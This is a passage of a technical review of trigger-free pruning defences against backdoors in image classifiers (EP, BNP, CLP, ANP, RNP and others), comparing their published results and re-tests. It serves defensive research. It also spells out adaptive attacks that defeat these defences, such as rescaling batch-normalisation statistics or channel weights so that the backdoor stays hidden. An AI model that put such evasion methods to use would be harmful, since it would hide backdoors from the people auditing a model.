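EP removes neurons below $\tau_h$ and BNP removes neurons above $\tau_K$. The multiplier $u$, which the derivation does not determine, was 3 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Tiny-ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues call the change between datasets "inevitable", but note that one value worked for all attacks on the same dataset and that a wide range of values gave good results. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compares many attacks and defences under common settings, found however that EP's threshold had a very strong effect on both attack success and clean accuracy. A defender with a new dataset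 can measure only clean accuracy.

An outlier rule also limits how many neurons it can catch. Suppose that a share $p$ of a layer's channels all have a divergence of 1 and the rest have 0. The mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so each abnormal channel lies $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean. That exceeds $u$ only if

$$p < \frac{1}{1+u^2}.$$

For $u=3$ the limit is 10% of the layer, and for $u=4$ it is about 6%. In a layer of 64 channels, BNP could therefore catch six equally abnormal channels on CIFAR-10, but would catch none if there were seven. Both methods need the backdoor to be concentrated in a few channels, so an attack such as Grond, which spreads its backdoor over many, might plausibly evade them. It is not known whether Grond does, because Xu, Koffas and their colleagues, who built it, did not include EP or BNP among the 17 defences they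 tested.

### The original results

Zheng and colleagues tested EP and BNP in the same set-up as the baselines, with seven attacks on each dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, they replaced the all-to-all attack with SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in every image. These are the attack success rates after pruning, in per cent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: EP | CIFAR-10: BNP | Tiny-ImageNet: EP | Tiny-ImageNet: BNP |
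|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 0.86 | 1.60 | 0.86 | 1.60 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 0.61 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Clean-label | 0.91 | 7.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| WaNet | 2.80 | 3.39 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Blended | 2.24 | 2.71 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Refool | 8.90 | 6.48 | 17.07 | 23.79 |
| Input-aware | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SSBA | – | – | 0.11 | 0.01 |

On CIFAR-10, no attack succeeded more than 8.9% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by less than a point. Both methods stopped both BadNets attacks, as methods based on a broader pattern should, whereas fine-pruning and peak-activation pruning had each failed on one of them. On Tiny-ImageNet, Refool was the only real exception to this success, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points.

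The paper's text overstates its results. It puts attack success on CIFAR-10 below 1%, but this holds for only six of the fourteen results. It also describes the Tiny-ImageNet backdoors as totally removed, which is not true of Refool. The BadNets figures are the same on both datasets to two decimal places, possibly because of a copying error. EP had the poisoned training data and the baselines did not, which accounts for part of its advantage over them.

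A further test shows how accurately the scores pick out backdoor neurons. Zheng and colleagues adjusted $u$ until attack success, which can only be measured with the trigger, fell below 10%, then counted the channels they had pruned. Against all-to-one BadNets and Blended, two or three channels were enough. Against Refool, EP had to remove 79 channels and BNP only 6. Against the clean-label attack, EP had to remove 19 and BNP 71. Both scores follow from the same assumption, so they should rank the same neurons highest. Such large gaps suggest that, in each case, one score ranked dozens of harmless channels above those responsible for the backdoor.

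The results also held on a second architecture, WideResNet-28-1, where the highest attack success rate after either method was 10.24%. This is a weak test of whether the results depend on architecture, because both networks are residual and use batch normalisation.

### What happens when there is less poison

The mixture formula predicts that both signals weaken as the poisoning rate falls. Take a backdoor neuron with variance 1 on both clean and triggered images, a clean mean of 0 and a triggered mean of 6, so that the humps are six standard deviations apart. At a 10% poisoning rate, the stored mean is $0.1\times 6 = 0.6$ and the stored variance is $1 + 0.1\times 0.9\times 36 = 4.24$. The divergence is then

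$$\tfrac12\log 4.24 + \frac{1+0.36}{2\times 4.24} - \tfrac12 \approx 0.38.$$

The same calculation at lower rates gives the following. The last column shows how far the neuron's entropy falls below the Gaussian maximum.

| Poisoning rate | Stored mean | Stored variance | Divergence (BNP) | Entropy shortfall (EP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 4.24 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 1.36 | 0.022 | 0.10 |
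| 0.05% | 0.003 | 1.02 | 0.00008 | 0.005 |

Going from 10% to 1% shrinks the divergence by a factor of 17 and the entropy shortfall by a factor of 4. Under this model, BNP should therefore degrade more than EP.

Zheng and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 with $u$ fixed at 3. The table gives attack success (%) after pruning for five of their seven attacks. The clean-label attack did not work at 1%, with or without a defence.

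| Attack | EP: 10% | EP: 5% | EP: 1% | BNP: 10% | BNP: 5% | BNP: 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-all | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 5.64 | 7.99 |
| Clean-label | 0.91 | 15.91 | – | 7.03 | 12.06 | – |
| WaNet | 2.80 | 10.13 | 14.17 | 3.39 | 1.78 | 1.24 |
| Refool | 8.90 | 4.51 | 24.08 | 6.48 | 2.08 | 21.22 |
| Input-aware | 0.94 | 1.83 | 5.21 | 0.64 | 2.14 | 4.19 |

Performance mostly gets worse, as predicted, but by much less than a factor of 17 might suggest, probably because the threshold is relative. Even a small divergence of 0.022 stands out if the other channels in the layer are lower. If each clean image counts as one independent value, an ordinary neuron measured on $n$ images has a divergence of about $1/n$ by chance, or 0.002 for 500 images. At a 1% poisoning rate, the signal in the example is still about ten times this noise.

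The same estimate helps explain why BNP needs so few images at a 10% poisoning rate. Zheng and colleagues removed the BadNets, clean-label and Blended backdoors with only ten clean images. Refool required more images, which they suggest is because the two humps in its distribution lie closer together.

The model is poor at predicting which method will get worse as the poisoning rate falls. Against WaNet, EP got steadily worse while BNP improved, the opposite of what the example predicts. Some of this could be chance, since the paper gives one figure per setting. WaNet was also a weaker attack at a 1% poisoning rate, with 46.82% success before any defence.

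Their lowest poisoning rate was 1%, but Narcissus can work at 0.05%. At that rate, the divergence in the example is about 25 times smaller than the noise from 500 images. BNP could still find the neuron if the humps were much further apart than six standard deviations, but an attacker can easily choose a low poisoning rate.

### What "invariant" leaves out

All of the attacks in the original comparison work by training on poisoned data. Zheng and colleagues excluded attacks that plant a backdoor by editing the weights, arguing that these assume a very powerful attacker. The exclusion matters a great deal for BNP, because if an attacker edits a network after clean training, the stored batch normalisation statistics come from clean images only. The backdoor neuron's activation distribution may still have two humps, but only someone with the trigger could see the second.

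BNP also requires batch normalisation. Transformers generally use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics afresh for each input and stores none. *BackdoorBench* lists EP as dependent on batch normalisation too, and *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) treats EP as inapplicable to a VGG19 network without it. EP's dependence is probably a limit of the published code, because the entropy of a neuron's pre-activations is well defined in any network.

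An attacker who knows about BNP can defeat it exactly. Batch normalisation computes $\gamma(x-\tilde\mu)/\tilde\sigma + \beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. The attacker replaces the stored $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ with the clean values $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and compensates by setting

$$\gamma' = \gamma\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad \beta' = \beta + \gamma\frac{\mu-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}.$$

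The layer gives the same output as before for every input, so the backdoor and the clean accuracy are unchanged, but the divergence is now zero. Zheng and colleagues themselves describe this kind of attack, which requires modifying the finished model but not retraining it. EP would be unaffected, but a defender who receives a finished model from the attacker is unlikely to have the poisoned data that EP needs.

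Removing the second hump itself is harder. They trained a BadNets network with a penalty on the squared difference between clean and triggered pre-activations in every neuron. With a strong penalty, training collapsed. With a weaker one, the attack worked, but EP cut its success rate to 9.23% and BNP cut it to 0.32%. They also tested two published attacks that push the internal representations of clean and triggered images together. One still succeeded 3.26% of the time after EP and 36.15% after BNP, and the other 24.65% and 37.4%. So an attacker can shrink the difference enough to weaken both methods, although the networks from these two attacks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary backdoored ones.

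### Re-tests by other groups

EP did much worse when another group ran it. *Neural Polarizer* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, tested EP at the same 10% poisoning rate. The figures below are attack success rates after EP, in per cent, for the attacks that appear in both papers.

| Dataset and attack | Zheng and colleagues | *Neural Polarizer* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets all-to-one | 0.86 | 1.26 |
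| CIFAR-10, BadNets all-to-all | 0.61 | 3.00 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 0.94 | 2.88 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 2.24 | 48.22 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 2.80 | 96.52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets all-to-one | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, input-aware | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSBA | 0.11 | 66.67 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Blended | 0.69 | 88.88 |

The two papers' results agree closely on BadNets and the input-aware attack but disagree completely on Blended, WaNet and SSBA. Both papers use the same attacks on the same datasets, so the difference must come from the details of training or the defence.

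*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) extends the comparison to ten attacks. Its CIFAR-10 figures for EP match those from 2023 to two decimals wherever the attacks overlap, so the two papers count as one test on that dataset. EP did not weaken Adap-Blend, one of the added attacks (74.28% before, 77.36% after). The average over all ten attacks was 32.21% for EP and 13.05% for fine-pruning, which reverses the original ranking. On German traffic signs, EP's average was 41.29%, with Blended still at 100% and SSBA at 99.32%.

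There are several possible explanations. The re-tests used PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18 that puts normalisation before each convolution instead of after it, so the values that EP scores come from a different point in the computation. EP is also sensitive to its threshold. Both papers describe giving every defence 5% of the training set as clean images, and neither mentions poisoned data for EP. If EP had only clean images, there would be no second hump to find, and the test would be unfair. However, the settings came from *BackdoorBench*, whose version of EP does use the poisoned dataset, and EP's near-perfect results against BadNets suggest that it had some poisoned data.

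The baselines' results also changed. Fine-pruning had failed against Blended in the original CIFAR-10 comparison, but it cut the attack's success rate to 10.17% in the re-test, where the defender had five times as many clean images. Some of the disagreement over EP may therefore reflect how much results vary across all these tests.

Wu and colleagues tested both EP and BNP and found that they had "diverse defense performance" across attacks. They inferred that activation distributions may vary a lot with the poisoning rate and the trigger, which comes close to directly denying that the distributions are invariant. This inference is somewhat more persuasive because Li Liu is an author of both *BackdoorBench* and the original paper.

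Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of BNP in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, which compared 16 defences against eight attacks on three datasets and four architectures, with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The median attack success rate after BNP was low and similar to fine-pruning's, and BNP rarely damaged clean accuracy, even with two clean images per class. But it had a long tail of failures. It did well against an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, but against Blended it was the worst of the eight defences they examined closely. The median also varied considerably between architectures. The poisoning rate made little difference to most defences, which fits the mild decline in the original experiment better than it fits the explanation in *BackdoorBench*.

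Dunnett and colleagues concluded that none of the observations behind the defences they tested could count as a universal characteristic of backdoors. They objected that BNP's evidence of mismatched statistics came from a single filter. This is a little harsh, because Zheng and colleagues also plotted their scores against backdoor sensitivity for whole layers. The most sensitive neurons in those layers had extreme scores, as did some false positives.

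None of these re-tests establishes whether the second hump was missing or the scores failed to detect it. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) gives some evidence for the hump. It uses the real trigger to compare the activations of clean and triggered images in the second-to-last layer of poisoned ResNet-18 networks, and finds that the two distributions differ greatly. But a network that sends triggered images to the wrong class must separate them from clean ones somewhere before its output, so a difference this late is almost inevitable. EP and BNP need a more specific pattern, in which a few neurons in a layer have scores that stand out from the rest. To find out whether the WaNet network in the re-test had such neurons, someone would have to plot its pre-activations using the real trigger.

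## Channels and neurons that are unusually sensitive

A trigger is a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output, so some part of a backdoored network must be very sensitive. Several pruning methods try to find that part without using the trigger. Some calculate how strongly each channel could respond to a change in the input. Others disturb the network's weights to find which neurons matter most. Researchers have tested these methods on many attacks, but most of the tests measure only how far attack success falls after pruning. Direct evidence that the sensitive neurons are the backdoor neurons covers far fewer attacks.

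### Sensitivity to the input

In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng and colleagues proposed a substitute for TAC that needs only the weights. It uses the Lipschitz constant of a function $g$, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. If $L$ is 5, no change to the input can move the output by more than five times its own size. They treat the path from the image to one channel's output as a function in its own right, with its own channel Lipschitz constant.

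The exact constant is hard to compute in a deep network, but the weights give an upper bound. A layer with weight matrix $W$ can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most $\sigma(W)$, the matrix's spectral norm, and ReLU cannot stretch it at all. The stretching factors multiply from layer to layer, so for channel $k$ of layer $l$

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)}).$$

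All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so only the first factor matters when comparing them. Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP) estimates this factor by merging any batch normalisation into the weights, reshaping the channel's filter into a matrix and taking the matrix's spectral norm, $\sigma(W_k)$. Like BNP, it prunes any channel whose score is more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean for its layer. CLP uses no images and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

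The definition of the Lipschitz constant already implies a connection with TAC. Applied to each clean image and its triggered copy, it gives

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)} \le \|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\|x-\delta(x)\|_2.$$

A channel with a low enough constant therefore can't have a high TAC under any attack. But a high constant doesn't guarantee a high TAC, because the constant allows for every possible change to the image and the trigger is only one of them. Experiments are needed to show whether high-scoring channels have high TAC.

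Some correlation should also appear in a clean network, because doubling a channel's weights doubles both its score and its TAC. Channels with large weights will therefore tend to rank high on both when a patch is added to the images. A plot for a clean network would show how much of the correlation comes from the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues' plot is for a ResNet-18 with an all-to-one BadNets backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and they write that their conclusion "generalizes various backdoor attacks".

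For the other attacks, the evidence is the drop in attack success. These are the attack success rates after CLP, in per cent. The Trojan attack designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons and then retrains the network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 1.38 | 0.61 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 1.06 | – |
| Trojan | 2.06 | 0.77 |
| Clean-label | 2.84 | 0.41 |
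| Blended | 1.90 | 0.74 |
| Input-aware | 9.88 | 8.70 |
| WaNet | 0.56 | 1.57 |
| SSBA | – | 0.42 |
| Average | 2.81 | 1.89 |

Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.67 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 on Tiny-ImageNet. CLP involves no fine-tuning, so the pruned channels must have included ones that each backdoor needed. This supports the criterion, but it is weaker evidence than a correlation with TAC, because CLP could have removed many harmless channels along with a few important ones.

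Zheng and colleagues also lowered $u$ gradually for each attack. Attack success usually collapsed well before clean accuracy fell, which suggests that the backdoor channels ranked near the top. The gap between the two drops was narrowest for the clean-label attack, and they suggest that its backdoor channels may have had less extreme scores. This is their only comment on the scores in other attacks, and it implies that the pattern varies.

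The right threshold also varies. They set $u$ to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny-ImageNet. For VGG-16, an older convolutional network, they found that the best value was about 9, which did not work on other architectures. Their general recommendation of 3 to 4 excludes the value they used on Tiny-ImageNet. Raising the threshold also reduces the maximum number of channels an outlier rule can catch. With $u=9$ the maximum is about 1.2% of a layer, which is less than one channel in a layer of 64, so CLP cannot prune anything from layers of that size, such as the first two in VGG-16.

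An attacker who edits the finished network can also lower a channel's score directly. In a plain chain of layers, the attacker can divide a channel's weights and constant by ten and multiply the next layer's weights on that channel by ten. This leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU satisfies $\phi(cz)=c\,\phi(z)$ for any positive $c$, but the channel's score and its TAC both fall by a factor of ten. Both quantities therefore depend partly on the scale of the channel's output, which has no bearing on how important the channel is to the backdoor. The next layer's scores may rise as a result of the edit, so hiding a backdoor this way would take some care.

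### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) avoids the problem of scale by changing each neuron's weights by a percentage. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, replace the output of neuron $k$ with

$$h_k = \phi\big((1+\delta_k)\,w_k^\top h + (1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big),$$

where $h$ is the previous layer's output and $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. They then search for the changes, across all neurons at once, that most increase the loss on clean images.

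Backdoored networks made more errors under these changes than clean ones did, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, although no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to backdoor neurons that are dormant on clean images. Suppose a clean image gives such a neuron a weighted sum of 2, and the neuron's constant is −2.3. The total is −0.3, so the neuron is dormant. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, the sum can rise to 2.8 and the constant can rise to −1.38, so the neuron fires with an output of 1.42, as if the trigger were there.

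This works only for neurons that are close to firing. If the weighted sum and the constant are both negative, no value of $\varepsilon$ below 1 will activate the neuron. The explanation also requires backdoor neurons to be dormant, and often they are not.

Wu and Wang measured this sensitivity on networks with BadNets, the input-aware attack and SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the image. Because poisoning can move extra images into the target class, they also checked whether this imbalance caused the sensitivity. A clean network trained on equally unbalanced data behaved much like an ordinary clean one. But their plots show the error rate of a whole network when every neuron changes. They support the claim that backdoored networks are fragile, but do not show whether the most fragile neurons are the ones that carry the backdoor.

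To choose which neurons to prune, ANP gives each one a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss on clean images, $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by its own number, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. The second keeps it accurate even under the most damaging changes. The method alternates between the two searches:

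1. It starts with every mask at 1.
2. For each batch of clean images, it takes one step towards the changes that increase the loss most.
3. It adjusts the masks to reduce the combined loss, and returns to step 2.
4. After 2,000 rounds, it prunes the neurons whose masks are below 0.2.

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 images are enough to learn the masks. In Wu and Wang's tests on CIFAR-10, ANP left attack success below 1% for five of six attacks and at 3.98% for the clean-label attack, averaged over five runs. They did not fine-tune the networks, so pruning alone removed these backdoors.

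Another experiment makes it harder to equate backdoor neurons with the most sensitive ones. Wu and Wang varied $\varepsilon$ and the number of steps in the inner search. With more steps, the search finds more damaging changes. The table shows attack success and clean accuracy for the Blended attack, in per cent.

| Steps | $\varepsilon=0.1$: attack success | $\varepsilon=0.1$: accuracy | $\varepsilon=0.4$: attack success | $\varepsilon=0.4$: accuracy |
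|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.19 | 93.62 | 0.46 | 93.44 |
| 2 | 13.40 | 93.07 | 1.30 | 94.07 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 92.95 | 5.30 | 93.57 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 92.72 | 31.34 | 94.28 |

A more thorough search helps with the small budget but hurts with the large one. Wu and Wang explain that with the large budget too many neurons become sensitive, so the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. A defender who chose the setting with the highest clean accuracy would pick ten steps with $\varepsilon=0.4$ and leave nearly a third of the attacks working. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the method on a known attack such as BadNets, and found that a value of $\alpha$ chosen this way also worked for Blended.

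Other groups' results include large exceptions. Zheng and colleagues found that, after ANP, attacks still succeeded 86.22% of the time for all-to-all BadNets on CIFAR-10 and 86.98% for WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet. An all-to-all attack has no single target class for errors to concentrate in, which might explain the first failure. However, in Wu and Wang's tests, ANP cut the success rate of an all-to-all version of the input-aware attack to 0.86%, so the settings may matter more than the type of attack. Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table also needs some caution, since ANP and another defence have identical entries in three of its seven rows, which suggests a copying error.

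### Unlearning the ordinary task

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, disturb the network by training it to fail. Their method, RNP, first adjusts all the weights to increase the loss on a few hundred clean images, and stops when accuracy is no better than guessing. It then freezes these damaged weights, $\hat\theta$, and gives each filter a mask that starts at 1. Next it adjusts the masks to recover accuracy on the same images:

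$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,L\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),\,y\big).$$

Finally, it returns to the original network and prunes the filters whose masks fell close to zero.

Their explanation is that unlearning changes individual weights and mostly damages the ones that ordinary images use, while recovery can only scale whole filters. Recovery therefore can't simply undo the damage, and the network has to reuse its backdoor filters to compensate. There may be a simpler reason. They note that the unlearned network tends to assign every clean image to the attacker's target class. A mask can only shrink a filter, so an obvious way to regain accuracy is to shrink the filters that push images towards that class. If so, RNP exploits the same weakness as ANP, which is that a damaged backdoored network misclassifies images as the target class.

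Li, Lyu and colleagues illustrate the mechanism only on BadNets. In their pictures of a ResNet-18's internal activations, the response to the trigger almost vanishes after recovery. They also tried other combinations, such as unlearning and recovering individual weights, but only the version used in RNP fully removed the response. They do not compare the masks with TAC.

Their evidence on attack success is much broader. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, RNP cut the average success rate from 96.34% to 5.03%. The highest rate after pruning was 15.24%, for the input-aware attack. Across five attacks on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the average after pruning was 8.87%. On CIFAR-10, RNP pruned between 28 and 155 neurons, at most about 3% of those in a ResNet-18. Since RNP doesn't fine-tune, this suggests that each of the twelve networks had a fairly small group of neurons whose removal largely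 disabled the backdoor.

For the feature-collision attack, one of the twelve, pruning a group of neurons could largely remove the backdoor, but sensitivity to weight changes was a poor guide to which neurons to prune. The attack trains the network so that backdoor features coincide with clean ones. ANP, which relies on that sensitivity, pruned 199 neurons and lowered clean accuracy from 94.67% to 81.97%, but attack success was still 74.75%. RNP pruned 155 neurons and left attack success at 1.80%, with clean accuracy at 90.93%.

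Li, Lyu and colleagues also built two adaptive attacks. The first trains the backdoored network to imitate the activations of a clean network. RNP cut its success rate to 13.22%, while ANP left it at 24.81%. The second perturbs the neurons that RNP identifies and then fine-tunes the network. RNP cut its success rate from 73.36% to 18.09%, while ANP left it at 54.01%.

They acknowledge that RNP works poorly when the attacker poisons 1% of the data or less, and that it reduces accuracy too much on EfficientNet, a lightweight architecture. When they increased the clean data to 5,000 images, clean accuracy fell below 30% on the networks with the clean-label and input-aware attacks. They suspect that both triggers resemble ordinary features, and that more unlearning therefore makes RNP prune clean neurons too.

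### How far each neuron's weights move

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, looked at what unlearning does to individual neurons. Clean unlearning increases the loss on clean images, as in RNP. Poison unlearning increases the loss on triggered images with the attacker's labels, which removes the backdoor but requires the trigger. After each process, they added up how far a neuron's weights had moved:

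$$\mathrm{NWC}_k = \sum_i \big|\theta^{\mathrm{ul}}_{k,i} - \theta^{\mathrm{bd}}_{k,i}\big|,$$

where $\theta^{\mathrm{bd}}$ are the weights of the backdoored network and $\theta^{\mathrm{ul}}$ those after unlearning. The neurons that moved most in clean unlearning also tended to move most in poison unlearning, so a defender might use the first to predict the second.

They plotted this for four attacks (BadNets, input-aware, SSBA and WaNet) in the last convolutional layer of a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. They describe a strong positive correlation but give no coefficient. This is stronger evidence than CLP's, which covers only one attack. However, some of the correlation may be unrelated to the backdoor. A neuron gets large gradients if it is often active and later layers depend heavily on it, and this can be true for both clean and triggered images.

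Clean unlearning, like fine-tuning, cannot change the weights of a neuron that is dormant on clean images, so ranking neurons by weight change puts dormant ones last, whereas fine-pruning puts them first. Lin and colleagues' measurements fit this, since the neurons whose weights changed most tended to be active on clean images and even more active on triggered ones. If weight change does find the backdoor neurons in these networks, those neurons aren't dormant, and average activation is the wrong way to look for them.

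Lin and colleagues also used the real trigger to compare five criteria with TAC. At a range of cut-offs, they counted how many of each criterion's top-ranked neurons were also among those with the highest TAC. Weight change had the most overlap at every cut-off, ahead of average activation, CLP, ANP and RNP. This is the right kind of test, but they describe it without naming the attack, so it is unclear how widely the ranking holds.

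Their ablations show that even the best of these rankings is not very selective. They set all the weights of the highest-ranked neurons to zero, adding neurons until attack success fell to 0.05% or less. On BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LF (an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger), clean accuracy fell by between 17 and 22 points. The drop was about 10 points when they zeroed only the 70% of those neurons' weights that had changed most. The cut-off is strict, but the drop in clean accuracy suggests that many of the neurons also helped classify clean inputs.

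The full defence zeroes the weights and then fine-tunes the network. It left an average attack success of 2.18% across eight attacks, with clean accuracy at 91.70%. Fine-tuning alone left 34.75%, so the ranking helps. But the final result is weak evidence of the ranking's precision, because fine-tuning repairs the damage to harmless neurons. In the same comparison, CLP left an average of 78%, ANP 37% and RNP 29%, all far above the figures in their original papers.

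Weight change also did worse in a later test. Iwahana and colleagues applied the method to six attacks on CIFAR-10, and the attacks still succeeded 47.38% of the time on average. WaNet succeeded 83.56% of the time, compared with 0.88% in Lin and colleagues' test. This was not an exact replication, because Iwahana and colleagues replaced the method's special fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning after the original version badly damaged accuracy in their networks.

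### Filters that are larger than they need to be

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, plotted their pattern for more attacks than any of the work above. They removed filters one at a time from shallow and deep layers of ResNet-18 networks and recorded the change in loss on clean images and on triggered images. The change on triggered images is closer than TAC to a direct test of whether a filter is a backdoor neuron. They tested six attacks: BadNets, Trojan, Blended, clean-label, input-aware and WaNet.

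Their claim concerns a filter's magnitude, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, relative to its usefulness. Networks usually train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so filters that do little tend to be small. A backdoor filter may do little for clean accuracy, but the backdoor task keeps its weights from shrinking. In their plots, most backdoor filters were therefore larger than clean filters that mattered equally for clean accuracy. Again, they report no coefficient for this pattern. The plots also contain many filters whose removal increased both the clean loss and the backdoor loss, so any rule that keeps or removes whole filters will sometimes either leave part of the backdoor in place or reduce accuracy.

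To use the pattern, they give each filter a mask and minimise

$$L(m) + \lambda\sum_{i} \|w_i\odot m_i\|_1,$$

where $L(m)$ is the masked network's loss on clean images, $w_i$ lists the magnitudes of the filters in layer $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Large filters cost the most to keep, so the masks shrink those that clean images don't need. This was enough for BadNets and WaNet. It did not thoroughly remove DFST, which trains its backdoor into the network's internal features, or LIRA, which learns an almost invisible trigger. Li, Jiang and Yi explain that backdoor filters in these attacks may be small, and so hard to tell from redundant ones. They therefore added an unlearning stage to shrink the clean weights first. Magnitude alone thus has at least two published exceptions, both found by the people who proposed it.

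These exceptions also matter for CLP, because its score is nearly the same quantity. A $3\times3$ filter becomes a matrix with nine columns, and for any such matrix

$$\sigma(W_k) \le \|W_k\|_2 \le 3\,\sigma(W_k),$$

where $\|W_k\|_2$ is the filter's magnitude. Before batch normalisation, the two scores can differ by at most a factor of three. If the backdoor filters in LIRA are small, CLP should tend to miss them. Yet Iwahana and colleagues found that CLP cut LIRA to 3.86% on CIFAR-10, though clean accuracy fell by nearly 6 points. Either batch normalisation changed the ranking, or the backdoor filters in their LIRA network weren't small.

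### Reconstructing TAC from clean data

In November 2025, Iwahana and colleagues tried to estimate TAC without the trigger. They work only in the layer just before the final classification, and define TAC there as the average signed change the trigger causes in each neuron's activation, so a neuron it suppresses gets a negative value. They reason that a trigger has to change this layer enough to make the network choose the target class, and that an inconspicuous trigger probably does little more. They therefore expect TAC to resemble the smallest change that would make the network assign every clean image to the target class.

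Let $\hat x_i$ be the layer's output on clean image $i$ and $w_j$ the final layer's weights for class $j$. For each class $k$, they look for the smallest single shift $s_k$ that makes $k$ win on every image:

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(s_k+\hat x_i)\ge 0 \ \text{ for all } j\ne k \text{ and all } i.$$

For each rival class $j$, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so a ten-class problem has nine constraints. A standard solver can then find the exact answer.

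The defender does not know the target class, so the method computes a shift for every class and looks for one that is unusually small. Training on triggered images pulls the boundary of the target class towards the clean data, so a smaller shift is enough to reach that class. Iwahana and colleagues tested BadNets, Trojan, Blended, WaNet, the input-aware attack and LIRA on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, always with one target class and 10% poisoning. The true target had the smallest shift in all 18 combinations of attack and dataset. On CIFAR-10, its shift was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below the mean, while the smallest shift in a clean network was 1.48 below.

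They also compared the shifts with real TAC. They report a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, shown as a scatter plot. On all three datasets, the top-ranked neurons overlapped with the highest-TAC neurons more consistently than those chosen by older criteria did. RNP was the most stable of the older criteria, whereas Lin and colleagues had found that weight change did best.

A correlation is easier to obtain in this layer than deeper in the network. The solution $s_k$ is a combination of the differences $w_k-w_j$, the directions that favour class $k$ over other classes. Any trigger that works must also move images in those directions, so the shift and TAC must agree to some extent. The result helps predict how the network will treat triggered images, but it doesn't locate the earlier neurons that detect the trigger.

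Iwahana and colleagues then used the shift to rank neurons and pruned those ranked highest. Their preferred defence instead fine-tunes the network to classify each clean image correctly both with and without the shift. These are the average attack success rates over the six attacks, in per cent.

| Dataset | No defence | Pruning | Pruning, then ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
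| CIFAR-10 | 99.71 | 46.02 | 47.87 | 2.43 |
| German traffic signs | 98.95 | 34.95 | 58.66 | 2.39 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.82 | 16.84 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Pruning was unreliable even with this closer estimate of TAC. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of the input-aware attack to 0.32% but left LIRA's at 87.60%. Ordinary fine-tuning after pruning raised BadNets' success rate from 37.74% back to 100%. When Xu, Koffas and their colleagues pruned by real TAC, they found a workable cut-off for every published attack, but they could adjust the cut-off while watching attack success. Iwahana and colleagues pruned a fixed share of neurons, in a layer where clean and backdoor features may already be hard to separate.

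Fine-tuning with the shift worked much better, though the accuracy of the reconstruction may have contributed little. Using the shift for a randomly chosen class at each training step raised the average on CIFAR-10 only from 2.43% to 4.73%. The method from *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, which doesn't try to identify backdoor neurons, left 1.14% in the same comparison, with clean accuracy about 2 points lower.

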